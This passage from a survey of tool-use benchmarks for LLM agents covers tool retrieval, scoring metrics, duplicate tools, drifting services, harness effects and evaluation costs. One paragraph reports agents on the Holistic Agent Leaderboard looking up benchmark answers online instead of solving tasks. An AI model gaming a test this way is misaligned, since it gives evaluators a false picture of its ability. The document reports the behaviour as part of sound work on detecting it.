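GPT-5's score fell from 68.1% with only the needed tools to 23.4% with about 220, but its interface accepted no more than 128 tools, so the harness pasted the descriptions into the prompt as ordinary text. When Lei and colleagues pasted the descriptions into Claude's prompt too, its score with 220 tools fell from 62.4% to 15.1%. GPT-5's drop is therefore probably due more to the pasted text than to the number of tools.

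The paper concludes that retrieval performs worse than exposing about 220 tools. However, those 220 were chosen by working out which servers the tasks need, while the retriever had to search all 65 servers. The fairer comparison is with exposing all 552 tools. Compared with that, retrieval lowered Claude's score by four points and raised Qwen's by eight. With 250 tasks, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

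### Separating the retriever's errors from the agent's

When a request needs one tool and the retriever searches once, the agent can succeed only if the retriever exposes the tool and the agent then chooses it:

P(correct tool chosen) = P(exposed) × P(chosen given exposed)

Li and colleagues report enough to calculate both parts for Alibaba's own catalogue of 3,616 tools. The model could not be shown the whole catalogue, because the descriptions overflowed its context from 752 tools onwards. Each retriever therefore picked 15 tools, and Qwen3.6-plus chose among them. The last column is the third divided by the second.

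| Retriever | Correct tool exposed | Correct tool chosen | Chosen given exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches both meaning and keywords | 98.2% | 81.6% | 83% |
| Matches meaning only | 83.1% | 72.1% | 87% |
| Trained on ToolBench | 78.6% | 70.6% | 90% |

With the best retriever, almost all the remaining errors came from the model's choice of tool. A better search could raise the exposure rate by at most 1.8 points, while the model failed to choose the correct tool on 16.6% of requests even though the search had exposed it.

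The same model seems to choose better as the retriever gets worse. A weak retriever probably misses the tools for harder requests, so the last column covers mostly easy ones. To compare how well a model chooses from different shortlists, an evaluator should use only the requests for which every retriever shortlisted the correct tool.

A poor retriever also limits every model's score, as in TRAJECT-Bench. In a separate part of ToolBottleneckBench, a retriever picks 16 tools from a catalogue of 2,048. A simple keyword search returned the required tools 19.4% of the time, so even a perfect model would have scored 19.4%. A retriever that first picked the application and then ranked its tools returned them 77.8% of the time. For all 21 configurations, changing the retriever raised the score more than switching to any other model would have.

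The most common kind of error differs between benchmarks. According to *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, retrieval errors account for about half of the failures on LiveMCPBench, whereas agents on PlanBench-XL had usually already retrieved a useful tool when they made an unproductive call.

### When the agent can search again

Suppose one search exposes the correct tool 60% of the time, and the agent chooses an exposed correct tool 90% of the time. It succeeds on 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% of requests. Now let it search a second time. After a miss, it notices half the time that none of the tools fits, and a new query again has a 60% chance of finding the right one. The exposure rate rises to

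0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.72

and success rises to 65%. The second search also adds distractors, though. If they lower the agent's choice rate from 90% to 85%, success is only 61%.

The formula still holds, but the exposure rate now depends on the agent as well as the retriever, because the agent has to notice a miss and word the next query well. An agent that settles for a plausible wrong tool never searches again, so the log records the right tool as missing even though a better agent would have found it.

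Repeated searching seems to help in large catalogues. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on selecting sets of tools. With 4,000 tools, the F1 score was 0.496 for a single retrieval and 0.573 for several rounds of searching. With 8,000 tools, the scores were 0.415 and 0.520. All the methods scored lower as the catalogue grew, but the advantage of repeated searching increased from about 8 points to 10.

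An agent with unlimited searches may keep searching for too long. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B on ten tasks with 2,000 tools, where the first retrieval found only 44% of the tools needed. When the agent could request more tools without limit, some tasks reached 23 calls and 900,000 tokens, and it succeeded on four of the ten. The paper then changed the procedure so that, after a miss, the agent first retried by writing code that could use the full catalogue, and could then request more tools at most twice. It succeeded on nine tasks.

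This result is weak evidence because it comes from ten tasks, each run once, and the retry over the full catalogue may have helped more than the limit did. It does show that low recall on the first search does not necessarily cap the final score when the agent has another way to reach the missing tools.

### Correcting a shortlist for chance

A retriever can raise its exposure rate simply by returning more tools. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, therefore compare it with what a random selection of the same size would achieve. Their measure is called Bits-over-Random:

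BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is the share of requests for which the shortlist contains at least one correct tool, and P_rand is the share that a random shortlist would achieve. For a catalogue of N tools, of which R are correct, and a shortlist of K,

P_rand = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)

With one correct tool, this is K/N. A score of 0 bits is no better than chance, and each additional bit doubles performance relative to chance.

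Suppose a retriever returns 15 tools out of 20 and includes the correct one 95% of the time. A random list of 15 would include it 75% of the time, so the retriever scores only 0.3 bits. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to tool retrieval and reports a success rate of 64.7% for five tools on ToolBench, which is lower than 95% but much further above chance.

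| Shortlist | Contains the correct tool | Chance | Bits-over-Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 (invented example) | 95% | 75% | 0.3 |
| 5 of 50 (as tested on ToolBench) | 64.7% | 10% | 2.7 |
| 5 of 3,251 (if the retriever had searched the whole catalogue) | 64.7% | 0.15% | 8.7 |

The paper's abstract gives the catalogue size as 3,251, but in this test the retriever ranked only 50 tools at a time, consisting of the correct tool and deliberately similar distractors. The correct chance rate is therefore 10%. Fifty similar tools are harder to rank than 50 random ones, but the formula accounts only for the number of tools.

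The choice of success rule matters even more. *The 99% Success Paradox* gives an example with 58 tools, of which four are relevant to the task. A random list of 20 contains at least one of them 83% of the time, so even a perfect retriever scores only 0.28 bits. The paper takes this as a sign that 20 is too many. But if the task needs all four tools, a random list of 20 contains them all only 1.1% of the time, and a perfect retriever scores 6.5 bits. The "at least one" rule therefore makes long shortlists look much worse than they are for tasks with several steps, which often need every relevant tool.

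Repantis, Gawde and colleagues also used the measure to train a small program that chooses the length of each shortlist. The program goes down the retriever's ranking one tool at a time, deciding at each one whether to stop. If the list contains the correct tool when the program stops, the reward is log₂(N/K), which is higher for shorter lists.

They tested the resulting lists with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 requests and a catalogue of 370 functions from the Berkeley leaderboard. Claude had to choose exactly one function. The last column shows their formula applied to the results, using the average length for the adaptive lists.

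| Shortlist | Average length | Correct tool exposed | Chosen given exposed | Correct tool chosen | Bits-over-Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one tool | 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 7.9 |
| Adaptive | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% | about 7.0 |
| Always five tools | 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% | 6.0 |

The paper emphasises the comparison between 93.1% and 87.1%, but these rates exclude every request for which the shortlist missed the correct tool. Across all requests, always showing five tools did slightly better than the adaptive lists, by about two requests in 120. Bits-over-Random ranks the three methods in the reverse order of their overall success. It is useful for exposing a retriever that succeeds only by returning nearly every tool, but it is a poor measure to optimise when choosing how many tools to show.

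The trade-off is clearest in the 23 requests where the retriever ranked the correct function second to fifth. With five tools, Claude always had the correct one and chose it 60.9% of the time. The adaptive lists included it 62.3% of the time, and when they did, Claude chose it 76.8% of the time, for an overall rate of about 48%. The shorter lists made the choice easier, but not enough to make up for the times the correct tool was missing.

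### Showing only the next tool

Filtering can remove distractors without losing the right tool if it selects tools by what the next step requires. Like PlanBench-XL, *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) describes each tool by its inputs and outputs. Its filter searches for the shortest chain of tools from the information the agent has to the result the user wants, and exposes only the first tool in the chain. To move a dentist appointment, the agent needs the event's ID, so it first sees only the tool that searches the calendar. Once it has the ID, it sees only the tool that updates an event.

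They tested four models on 102 synthetic tasks with a catalogue of 100 tools:

| Exposed tools | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| The 5 with the best keyword match | 61% | 2.36 |
| The 10 with the best keyword match | 72% | 1.93 |
| Only the next tool in the shortest chain | 99% | 0.01 |

Keyword matching cut the tool menu by 95% but made the agents perform worse. A request to find an email and draft a reply matches the tools for searching, sending and archiving emails, but only the search tool is useful until the agent knows which email the user means.

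The 99% result is weaker evidence about the agents, because the filter works from the same kind of declared inputs and outputs that define the tasks. It exposes a single tool, which leaves the agent almost none of the decisions that the test measures. With the filter, Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 48% to 94%, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools exposed. Someone would also have to write the declarations for a real catalogue and keep them up to date.

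### When the full catalogue wins

Past runs can also show which tool usually comes next. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) describes a retriever built from records of successful runs. Given the calls the agent has made since the user's last message, the retriever finds the tools that followed the same calls in earlier runs and ranks them by how closely those earlier conversations resemble the current one. Tests in October 2026 covered four models in six environments. In 21 of the 24 combinations, the model chose the next tool more accurately from the retriever's shortlist than from the full catalogue.

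The main exception was τ³-bench's banking domain, where the recorded runs average 40 calls and the catalogue holds 103 tools. With shortlists of five or ten, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 did better with the full catalogue than with any version of TRACER, by at least 3.4 and 2.1 points respectively. Two tools account for half of the calls in this domain. General tools such as the document search can be useful at almost any point, so the preceding calls are little help in predicting when an agent will need them. A version of TRACER that always exposes three general tools recovered 5.8 points for GPT-5.4 and beat the full catalogue for the other two models, GPT-5.4 mini and Mistral Large 3.

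Retrieving tools by their descriptions did much worse. In an environment with only 46 tools, Grok-4 chose correctly 62.4% of the time when it was given all of them, but 35.8% when it was given the ten whose descriptions best matched the conversation. A shortlist can therefore lower accuracy more than the distractors it removes would, especially when the catalogue is small enough to show in full.

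All these figures come from a test that replaces each wrong choice with the recorded call before the next step, so that one error cannot cause another. The test also counts a valid call in a different order as wrong. When GPT-5.4 continued from its own choices instead, TRACER's advantage mostly disappeared. On a 128-tool catalogue, GPT-5.4 completed 58.3% of the tasks with TRACER at its best setting, against 58.2% with the full catalogue. Across three catalogue sizes, TRACER did worse than the full catalogue at 8 of 12 settings. An early mistake led the agent into a sequence that no earlier run had followed, and TRACER then fell back on matching descriptions. GPT-5.4 mini, which had more trouble with the full catalogue, still gained up to 15 points with TRACER.

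## When does a benchmark score fail to describe real tool use?

A larger catalogue affects the answer key as well as the agent. When an evaluator writes a reference answer that calls `lookup_order`, that may be the only tool that can find an order. If the company later connects a second server with its own order tool, the unchanged reference answer becomes wrong.

### Duplicate tools and wrong labels

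Suppose the second server offers `orders_get`, which reads the same database as `lookup_order` and returns the same fields. An agent follows the whole refund procedure but uses `orders_get` at the second step. The table compares this run with the one that skips the eligibility check.

| Run | Exact match | Inclusion | Precision | Order agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the procedure, using `orders_get` | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
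| Skips the eligibility check | 0 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Follows the procedure, with the two order tools treated as one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the original label, the correct run scores no better than the one that breaks the rules, and it scores worse on precision. The last row shows the usual fix. The evaluator puts interchangeable tools into an equivalence class, and the program replaces each tool's name with its class name before comparing the sequences. The program also has to translate the arguments if the tools use different names for the same field, such as `order_id` and `number`.

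Whether two tools are interchangeable depends on the task. If `orders_get` left out the customer's name, an agent could still use it to tell a customer where a parcel is, but not to confirm who placed the order. Evaluators therefore need to define classes of interchangeable tools for each step of each task, not once for the whole catalogue.

Even uncommon duplicate tools can lower a correct agent's score. If each tool in a six-call reference has a 10% chance of having one exact duplicate, a flawless agent that picks between duplicates at random matches the reference only 74% of the time.

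TRAJECT-Bench keeps only one tool for each function, such as one flight search out of several, and keeps closely related tools only if they take different arguments. This makes the grading deterministic. But an agent connected to several MCP servers has to choose among overlapping tools that may differ in coverage or in how current their data is, and a TRAJECT-Bench score is weak evidence of how well it would choose.

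Tools that share only a name seem to cause few errors. In DynamicMCPBench, half of the eight distractors on each task have the same name as a needed tool but belong to another server. Kamiński and colleagues found that agents called the right tool on the wrong server in 0.2% of runs. The harness puts the server's name in front of each tool's name, which probably helps.

DynamicMCPBench keeps duplicate tools and lists up to twelve acceptable tools for a step. Kamiński and colleagues checked 67 listed alternatives by hand and found them all equivalent, but did not measure how many equivalent tools the lists had missed. In their test of judges, the judges overturned 9.8% of failed tool checks on tasks that put tools from the same server side by side, and 1.8% on tasks where the tools only looked alike, which suggests that the lists miss more equivalent tools on the first kind of task.

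Equivalence classes cannot help when one call can replace several. *MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from route planning. Some models passed two addresses directly to a route planner, while others first converted each address to coordinates, making three calls instead of one. To accept both, a grader has to compare the effects of the calls or have a list of all valid call sequences.

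### Services that change

The web services in ToolBench began to fail within months of its release. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write calls to these services, and only 44.4% worked. The rest returned errors or lacked authorisation. When the researchers reran four of the original agents on one group of tasks, all four scored lower than *ToolLLM* had reported.

The grader also made scores unstable, because ToolBench passed any run on a task that the grader labelled unsolvable. In one test with 200 tasks, the grader accepted only 17 answers as solutions but reported a pass rate of 50.5%, after labelling 68 tasks unsolvable. Repeating the test changed those labels and therefore the score.

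StableToolBench put a virtual server between the agent and the services. It handles each call as follows:

1. It looks for the same tool and arguments among about 165,000 stored responses.
2. If it finds none, it calls the real service.
3. If the service fails, GPT-4 writes a reply from the tool's documentation and up to five real responses.
4. It stores the new reply and returns it whenever an agent makes the same call again.

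Guo and colleagues also used three language models to decide in advance which tasks were solvable, which left 765 of the original 1,100.

Repeated runs became much more consistent but less realistic. A stored reply depends only on the tool and its arguments, so it cannot reflect what the agent has done between calls. If the refund desk ran on such a server, an agent could look up an order, refund it and look it up again, and the server would return "paid" both times. A careful agent checking its work might then try to refund the order again. This matters less for ToolBench's many lookup tasks than it would for tasks that change records.

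Simulated replies can also contain invented facts, such as a hotel price. A judge can check that the agent reported the invented price correctly, but not that the agent could have found the real one. Agents meet fewer outages than they would in real use, because a simulator can nearly always produce some reply. Guo and colleagues did keep some recorded errors for realism.

A successor, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, replaced GPT-4 with a model trained to imitate the services. One version learned from about 110,000 recorded calls. Such training can make the format and style of replies more realistic, but it can't supply today's price for a particular hotel.

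*Notation Matters* (2026), which compares compact formats for tool descriptions and results, ran its agents on the solvable tasks in StableToolBench. It used GPT-4 to judge some models and a smaller DeepSeek model to judge the others, so the scores of models with different judges are not comparable. Its comparisons of formats are unaffected because each model kept the same judge throughout.

When MCP arrived, Mo and colleagues described it as a stable interface that would overcome the instability of web services. Measurements by Kamiński and colleagues suggest that the interface is stable but the data behind it still changes. As described earlier, most of the calls they repeated returned something different, but only 0.4% of the 938 that completed had broken because a schema had changed or a record had disappeared. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. Counting all of those as permanent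 failures gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of broken calls.

Drift also varies by subject. Servers for software developers returned the same result 90% of the time, while searches of scholarly and government sources did so 19% to 25% of the time. Comparing live answers with a stored answer key would therefore penalise an agent more on research tasks than on programming tasks, even if it did equally well on both.

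The best remedy so far is to score against recorded results, as DynamicMCPBench does, even though this marks agents as failing when they take new routes. Evaluators can periodically rerun the reference solutions on the live servers to find tasks that no longer match the recorded results and need replacing.

### The agent or its documentation

A model has no access to a tool's code, so it chooses tools by their names, descriptions and schemas. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) defined 18 kinds of "smell", a programmers' word for a sign of a likely fault, and looked for them in these texts across 10,831 MCP servers. They found repeated tool names in 73% of the servers, descriptions that gave the wrong meaning for an argument in 3,449 (32%), and descriptions that did not explain what the tool returns in 3,093 (29%). Hasan and colleagues (2026), cited by Kamiński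 and colleagues, found at least one smell in 97% of MCP tool descriptions.

Wang and colleagues then altered descriptions to see how the defects affected a model's choices. The largest effects came from making clear what a tool does and when to use it, which raised selection by 11.6%, and from accuracy, which raised it by 8.8%. The accuracy effect presumably comes from the wording, because a model that can't see the code can't check whether a description is accurate. A false description written in the same way might be selected just as often.

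In another test, several servers did the same job, but only one had a description that met the researchers' standard. The model selected that server 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%, which corresponds to an even choice among five. This preference would matter a great deal to someone who wants agents to use their server, but it is little evidence of task success, because any of the servers could have done the job. It can still lower a score based on reference labels, because an agent would match a label naming one of the other four servers only 7% of the time on average.

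These experiments measured which tool the model selected, but a model can select a tool more often without finishing more tasks. An agent can pick the right tool and still fill in the wrong argument, or pick a poor tool, see the result and try again. Testing whether better descriptions improve success would require running the same agent through whole tasks with both the original and the rewritten descriptions.

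Benchmarks differ in which tool descriptions they show the agent. TRAJECT-Bench uses descriptions that He and colleagues rewrote after testing the tools. In their example, the original description was little more than "Get price", and the rewritten version added that the tool returns at most 50 items per page and gives a price, a currency and a time. DynamicMCPBench shows the descriptions as the tools' developers wrote them, so an agent may do worse there partly because the documentation is worse.

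A score measures the agent and the tool documentation together. Suppose agent A completes 60% of tasks with the original tool descriptions and 80% with rewritten ones, while agent B completes 70% and 75%. B is the better choice for a company that connects its agent to public servers, and A is better for one that writes its own tools and documents them well. A benchmark that reports only one condition will mislead one of these companies.

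Evaluators can also hold the agent fixed and test the tools. Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* describes a harness for doing this with a software library. The library's maintainers run agents on tasks that use it, and the results help them see how to make it easier for agents to use.

### Generated catalogues and tasks

Fan and colleagues drew on marketplaces with more than 4,000 MCP servers in over 40 categories. The published test has only 87 tools in six categories.

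| Category | Tools | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | 32 | 500 |
| Payments | 6 | 310 |
| Files | 11 | 241 |
| Web browser | 32 | 187 |
| Search | 5 | 181 |
| Finance | 1 | 90 |

The finance category has only one tool, so it provides little evidence of how well an agent chooses among finance tools. A third of the tasks concern maps, so an overall average would depend heavily on how well an agent plans routes.

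The tasks were generated from the tools. For the simplest tasks, a program picked a tool at random, with each tool in the category equally likely. A language model wrote a template for a request, filled in places or dates and reworded the result. Filters then removed impossible requests, such as a train journey from New York to Tokyo. The tasks cover what the tools can do, but they don't show what people ask for or how often. A real payments agent may use two of the six tools for most of its work.

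The scores show how much the condition of marketplace tools can matter. Fan and colleagues checked whether each call matched the reference, then whether running it gave the expected result. These are some of the results from mid-2025:

| Category and model | Call matches the reference | Call gives the expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Files, Qwen3-coder | 91% | 87% |
| Web browser, Qwen3-coder | 89% | 29% |
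| Maps, Qwen3-coder | 78% | 31% |
| Maps, GPT-4o | 61% | 36% |

Qwen3-coder wrote matching calls about equally often for files and for the browser, but its browser calls gave the expected result only a third as often as its file calls. Fan and colleagues say that tool reliability is one of the main influences on how often calls give the expected result, especially for tools that connect to outside services. On maps, the two measures rank the models differently. Some of GPT-4o's mismatched calls may have been valid alternatives of the kind described above.

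Model-built catalogues avoid unreliable services but can be unrealistic in other ways. In PlanBench-XL, every tool has clean, declared inputs and outputs, and most of the tools were deliberately added as padding. This helps isolate one difficulty at a time, but a company's catalogue is more likely to contain tools that overlap because different teams built them, or that work only for staff with the right permissions.

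When a language model writes the tasks, some of its reference answers may be wrong. Human reviewers judged 99% of DynamicMCPBench's questions valid, but only 79% of its reference answers fully correct. A grader that compared final answers with these references could mark good answers wrong on about a fifth of the tasks. The benchmark avoids this by mainly scoring the effects of tool calls.

A model may also have an advantage on tasks that its own family wrote. On DynamicMCPBench, GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on tasks written by GLM models and 46.4% on the rest. Without the GLM-written tasks, it fell from second place to third. GPT-5.4 mini had a larger gap, of 28 points, but the average advantage across models was only half a point. Some families' tasks may have been easier. Having several families write the tasks limits the effect of any such advantage, as does publishing each model's score without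 its own family's tasks.

*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) argues that domain experts should write or specify the tasks, and that the tasks should have real business value. This costs more than generating them, and an expert's tasks may still suit only one company. Companies could instead generate tasks from their own tools. Kamiński and colleagues built their software so that users could run it on their own servers, but they list private systems among the settings where they have not tested it.

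### The same model in a different harness

In November 2026, Hugging Face published a guide to building agent evaluations. PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of software that people often call "the harness". The agent harness turns the model's output into actions and is part of the system being tested. The evaluation harness measures that system by running each task several times and collecting the scores.

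The guide cites an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The auditors kept the same OpenAI models but replaced OpenAI's Codex agent harness with one called Terminus-2, and accuracy fell by as much as 29.9 points. The gap narrowed when they allowed more time per task, so it was largely due to how much each setup could finish before the deadline, and less to which tasks it could solve. The response limit in ToolBottleneckBench had a similar effect.

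*Using Braintrust to eval agentic setups from large-scale Hugging Face data* (Wang, 2026) reports even larger differences. With the model and benchmark fixed, success ranged from 12% to 92% depending on the harness, and the choice of harness explained about seven times as much of the variation as the choice of model. Braintrust sells evaluation software, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The ratio also depends on the sample, since a few badly configured harnesses would raise it and a few very weak models would lower it.

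Neither comparison used a large tool catalogue. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* comes closer. It has 802 tasks from two existing benchmarks, and adds tools, written skills or specialist agents to the harness in stages while the model stays the same. Models sometimes failed tasks that they had solved before the additions. The largest loss on earlier tasks was 34.7%, when the harness added specialist agents. An agent's earlier score may therefore no longer hold after a company adds a server.

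An evaluator comparing models can handle these differences by running all of them in the same harness, with enough time and tokens that the limits rarely end a run. A buyer choosing a product should instead test each model in the harness that comes with it. A leaderboard that mixes results from the two methods can rank a model first because its developer spent longer on the harness.

### Leaked items and saturation

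Any public benchmark's test items can leak into a model's training data, and tool-using agents can also find them during the test. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks and used language models to inspect the logs. It found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. Someone who read only the final answers could have mistaken this for success.

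A catalogue of hundreds of tools makes it easier for an agent to find a benchmark's tasks and answers online during a run, because the catalogue is likely to include a web search or a browser. An evaluator can block pages that contain the tasks and search the logs for the benchmark's name. Neither measure detects whether the model saw the tasks in training, but using fresh or private tasks makes that less likely.

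Private tasks are harder for outsiders to check. Artificial Analysis, which compares models, said in October 2026 that 60% of its Intelligence Index came from tests with private tasks or answers. If a fifth of those answers were wrong, as in DynamicMCPBench, outsiders could not find the errors by reading them. Hugging Face's guide proposes that evaluators protect the test items but publish the harness, the scoring method and the reasons for the task design. The guide also mentions a trial by Google DeepMind in which secure hardware hid the test prompts from the model's owner and the model's weights from the evaluator.

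Scores also become less informative as a benchmark saturates. When the best agents pass nearly every task, faults in the test cause a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks are impossible to pass because of faults. When the best agent scores 60%, those tasks account for 50 of its 400 failures. At 90% they account for half of its failures, and at 95% for all of them. MCP-Atlas, where the leading score in October 2026 was 88.1%, may be approaching the point where its own errors account for a large share of the failures.

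Tasks that no agent passes are also suspect. On DynamicMCPBench, all 24 models solved the same 2% of tasks and none solved another 31%, so only about two-thirds of the tasks help tell the models apart. The 104 tasks whose reference run does not meet the requirements were 4.3 times as likely as the others to go unsolved by every model. Evaluators should confirm that a known solution passes a task before calling it hard.

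Steunebrink recommends limiting a benchmark to tasks that current frontier models can partly solve. This makes the benchmark better at separating models, but evaluators then have to replace tasks as models improve. Scores from different years are comparable only if the evaluator reruns some older models on the new tasks.

### What a report should state

In the Hugging Face guide *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh (2026) asks evaluators to check that their results support their claims. In the guide's worked example, a physics laboratory wants an agent to fit curves to the peaks in a graphene sample's spectrum and report a ratio that indicates defects. A script written before any models were tested skipped the fitting and just read off the heights of the peaks. It got the right ratio on all eight tasks, so checks on the fitted curves were added.

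One model, gpt-oss-120b, failed 13 times, but the logs showed that it had produced no results file in 11 of those runs. The other two failed because of a bad fit. The score alone would have suggested that the model was poor at analysing spectra, when its main problem was delivering the result. With only eight synthetic spectra and three runs of each, the example is too small to rank models, but it shows why a report should include how runs failed as well as how many.

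Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub*, sums up the guide's subject as choosing the claim, checking the verifier, reporting uncertainty and deciding what to make public. A tool-use benchmark also needs to state how it dealt with duplicates, changing data and descriptions. Here is what an invented report on the refund desk might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent can handle English refund requests under the policy of March 2026 |
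| System tested | Model version and reasoning setting; agent harness version |
| Limits | 50 calls, 16,000 tokens per response and ten minutes per task |
| Tools | 400 in the catalogue; each search exposes four more; descriptions as the developers wrote them |
| Duplicates | `lookup_order` and `orders_get` count as the same tool |
| Data | Test database, reset to its state of 3 June before every run |
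| Grader | Checks the order records, and checks the log for an eligibility check before any refund |
| Tests of the grader | The known solution passes all 200 tasks; a script that skips the eligibility check passes no task that requires a refund |
| Result | 122 of 200 tasks, or 61% (95% interval: 54% to 68%), with one run per task |
| Failures | 40 runs never found a required tool, 25 used it wrongly and 13 hit a limit |
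| Public material | Harness, grader and 40 of the tasks with their logs |

A reader could tell from this that better search might help more than a better model, and that the result doesn't measure performance on requests in German or reliability over repeated runs. Someone with a different harness could also see which settings to copy before comparing scores.

These details matter even more because second measurements are rare. Research cited in the Hugging Face guide found that only one source had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

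## What does grading cost, and where can it be cut?

Few results get a second measurement, partly because the first is expensive. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* spent about $40,000 on its 21,730 runs, or $1.84 per run, and it tested most configurations only once. An evaluator's total bill has this form:

cost = N × r × (a + f + j) + H + W

Here N is the number of tasks and r is the number of runs per task. For each run, a is the cost of the agent's tokens, f is the tool fees, and j is the cost of the judge's tokens. H is the cost of human labels, and W is the one-off cost of writing the tasks and checks.

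Tool fees are often small. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists web searches at $10 per 1,000, so ten searches add ten cents to a run. The agent's tokens usually cost far more, especially when the harness exposes many tools.

### What a large catalogue adds

The harness sends the descriptions of all exposed tools with every request, and the provider bills them as input. Anthropic's five-server setup uses about 55,000 tokens for 58 tools. At that rate, 500 exposed tools would take about 474,000 tokens per request.

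Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Reading input that the provider has already cached costs $0.20 per million tokens. Storing it for five minutes costs $10 per million, which is 1.25 times the normal input price.

The table uses those prices in an example. The agent takes 25 turns, each adding 4,000 tokens to the conversation, including 500 that the agent writes. A judge with the same input price reads the conversation once. In the last two columns, the agent starts with a search tool and takes four extra turns to find 20 tools. The calculation counts all 20 tools from the first turn, which slightly overstates their cost.

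| Cost of one run | 500 tools, no caching | 500 tools, caching | Tool search, no caching | Tool search, caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | $94.83 | $7.02 | $4.52 | $0.30 |
| Rereading the conversation | $9.60 | $1.18 | $12.99 | $1.42 |
| Agent's output | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.58 | $0.58 |
| Judge's input | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.93 | $0.93 |
| Total | $105.73 | $9.50 | $19.02 | $3.23 |

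Caching cuts the cost of the 500-tool run by 91% without changing what the model reads, so evaluators should use it before trying other savings. But if a tool call takes longer than the cache's five-minute lifetime, the harness has to store the descriptions again for another $4.74.

Tool search saves $87 per run without caching but only about $6 with it.

The number of tokens per tool is uncertain. Li and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud measured the descriptions of the same 60 network-management tools with several models, and got 92,924 tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 and 27,100 with GPT-5.2. At those rates, 500 tools would take from 226,000 to 774,000 tokens. Anthropic warns that its newer models may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text, which could raise the 474,000 in the illustration to 640,000.

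A large tool catalogue also takes a model time to process. In the Alibaba measurements, Qwen3-Max took more than 100 seconds to respond with 120 tools exposed, and more than 200 seconds with 180.

The number of tokens the agent rereads grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. In the illustration, the agent rereads 1.2 million tokens over 25 turns, but would reread 4.9 million over 50. The judge reads the finished run once, so the number of tokens it reads only doubles.

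Human work can cost more than all these tokens. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 tasks three times each at $9.50 per run, which costs $5,700. Labelling 100 of those runs takes people an hour each, which costs $5,000 at $50 an hour. Writing and testing each task takes four hours, which adds $40,000 at the same rate. The first agent then costs $50,700 to evaluate, and each later agent costs $10,700 because the tasks can be reused.

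### What evaluators have paid

Measured costs vary widely between tests and between models on the same test. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) compiles costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) takes its costs from the OpenHands Index, which runs different models in one agent harness. The newest figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

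| Test | Agent | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline, by March 2026 | Median agent | $0.44 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, by March 2026 | Median agent | $3.26 |
| GAIA, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $0.74 |
| GAIA, June 2026 | Claude 5 | $7.91 |
| Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | $26.54 |

Fable 5.2 also took 44 minutes per task on the index, compared with a median of about 13 minutes for similar models. The model processed about 103 input tokens for every output token. The index combines nine evaluations, including coding, science and business workflows, but does not test large tool catalogues.

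The best recent figures for tool catalogues are token counts from Mazhar, Maekawa and Bhutani (2026). In *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively*, they tested BRIA, an agent method, on a combined catalogue of 1,897 tools from PlanBench-XL and MCP-Atlas. Depending on the model, BRIA used 410,000 to 610,000 input tokens per MCP-Atlas task and 660,000 to 1,020,000 per PlanBench-XL task. At Fable 5.2's price, that would cost about $3 to $8 per task without caching.

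Dollar figures go out of date quickly. Fable 5.2, for example, costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1 did. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of scientific tasks, handles this by calculating every agent's cost from the same frozen price list. Publishing token counts, with cached input listed separately, lets readers apply current prices.

A faulty harness can waste the money spent on an evaluation. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard had to discard a large set of runs it had already paid for after finding that one of its τ-bench harnesses leaked test data to the agent. Reading the logs of a few trial runs first costs little and may catch such a fault.

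### How much precision more tasks buy

With one run per task and a pass rate of p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

The margin is widest at a pass rate of 50%. Halving it takes four times as many tasks.

| Tasks | Margin near a 50% pass rate | Cost at $9.50 per run | Cost at $26.54 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | ±10 points | $900 | $2,500 |
| 384 | ±5 points | $3,600 | $10,200 |
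| 1,000 | ±3 points | $9,500 | $26,500 |

Repeating a task adds less information than running a new one, because some tasks are simply easier for an agent than others. If an agent always passes one task and always fails another, running both again reveals nothing new. With r runs per task, the margin becomes

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × [q + (1 − q)/r] / N)

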